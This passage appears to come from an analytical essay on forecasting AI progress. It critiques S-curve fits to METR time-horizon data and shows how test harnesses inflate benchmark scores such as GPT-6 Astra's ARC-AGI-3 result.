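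The evidence for these curves was thin from the start. They were fitted to 15 models, the last from November 2025. The two-curve model fit the horizons more closely than METR's exponential did, but it has more adjustable parameters, and Ge and colleagues measured its errors on the same data they had used to fit it. They also fitted a simpler model, a single S-curve with its midpoint in June 2025. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, and GPT-5 came out two months after this one's midpoint, so the ceiling could be at most about twice GPT-5's horizon. METR's January figure for GPT-5 was 214 minutes, which implies a ceiling of roughly seven hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in the month the paper appeared.

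The two-curve forecast was also too low before its predicted slowdown. Up to July, it nearly matched METR's seven-month doubling trend. Extending that trend from GPT-5's horizon gives about seven hours by March 2026, but METR estimated at least 16 hours for the model it evaluated that month. This is equally evidence against the seven-month doubling, and it favours the faster exponential.

METR's ceiling prevents a direct test after July, so the evidence has to come from other measures. Under the two-curve model, the contribution from reasoning could at most double after June, and the contribution from the underlying models could grow by less than a factor of two. The best score on Epoch's index rose 4.5 points between June and September. Using the conversion from Ho and colleagues, that is about a doubling of the horizon in three months, although they derived the conversion from models no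 stronger than GPT-5. The multiplier in *TasteVal* was still on its steep line when Opus 5.5 came out in late September. These results don't look like the start of a plateau, but a few months of data can't rule one out.

A defender of the model could add a third S-curve for whatever technology arrived in 2026, and the fit would be good again. Ge and colleagues say that a breakthrough would extend the growth. That makes the general idea nearly impossible to refute unless its supporters say beforehand which technologies count and when each should stop producing gains. This problem also affects the question of new abilities, because a succession of new technologies and a steady improvement of old ones could produce the same smooth curve.

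### What the test set-up contributes

A score can depend heavily on the harness, the software that presents the test to a model and passes on its responses, but all these comparisons attribute the score to the model alone. On 3 September the ARC Prize Foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with a standard harness, the figure already mentioned, and 99.9% with a harness that had features OpenAI had designed to manage what information stays available to the model during a long session.

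The set-up accounts for 37 percentage points, more than the gain from July to September on the standard harness. Someone who compared July's 30.2% with the 99.9% would credit the new model with a gain that came largely from the new software around it. The foundation compares models using the standard result. Many of the scores in Epoch's index come from outside sources with varying set-ups, and when a model has scores from several settings, Ho and colleagues take the highest. If companies have become better at building such software, some of the measured acceleration may come from the software rather than the models.

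The lower score also shows that a model can have an ability without using it. With the standard harness, Astra failed on much of what it could do when it had help managing its context. If later reinforcement learning taught it to keep such notes for itself, its standard score might rise from 63% to nearly 100%. Astra would have gained the habit of keeping notes, but much of the puzzle-solving ability behind the higher score would have been there already.

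The latest evidence about the pace of progress comes from an independent assessment of Anthropic, not a benchmark. According to Globaia, METR published the assessment on 5 November and estimated that the pace of progress there has about doubled. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment much more than is ideal, and Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. Even if the estimate is right, a laboratory can double its pace by running more experiments with AI help, and each new model could still be only more reliable than the last.
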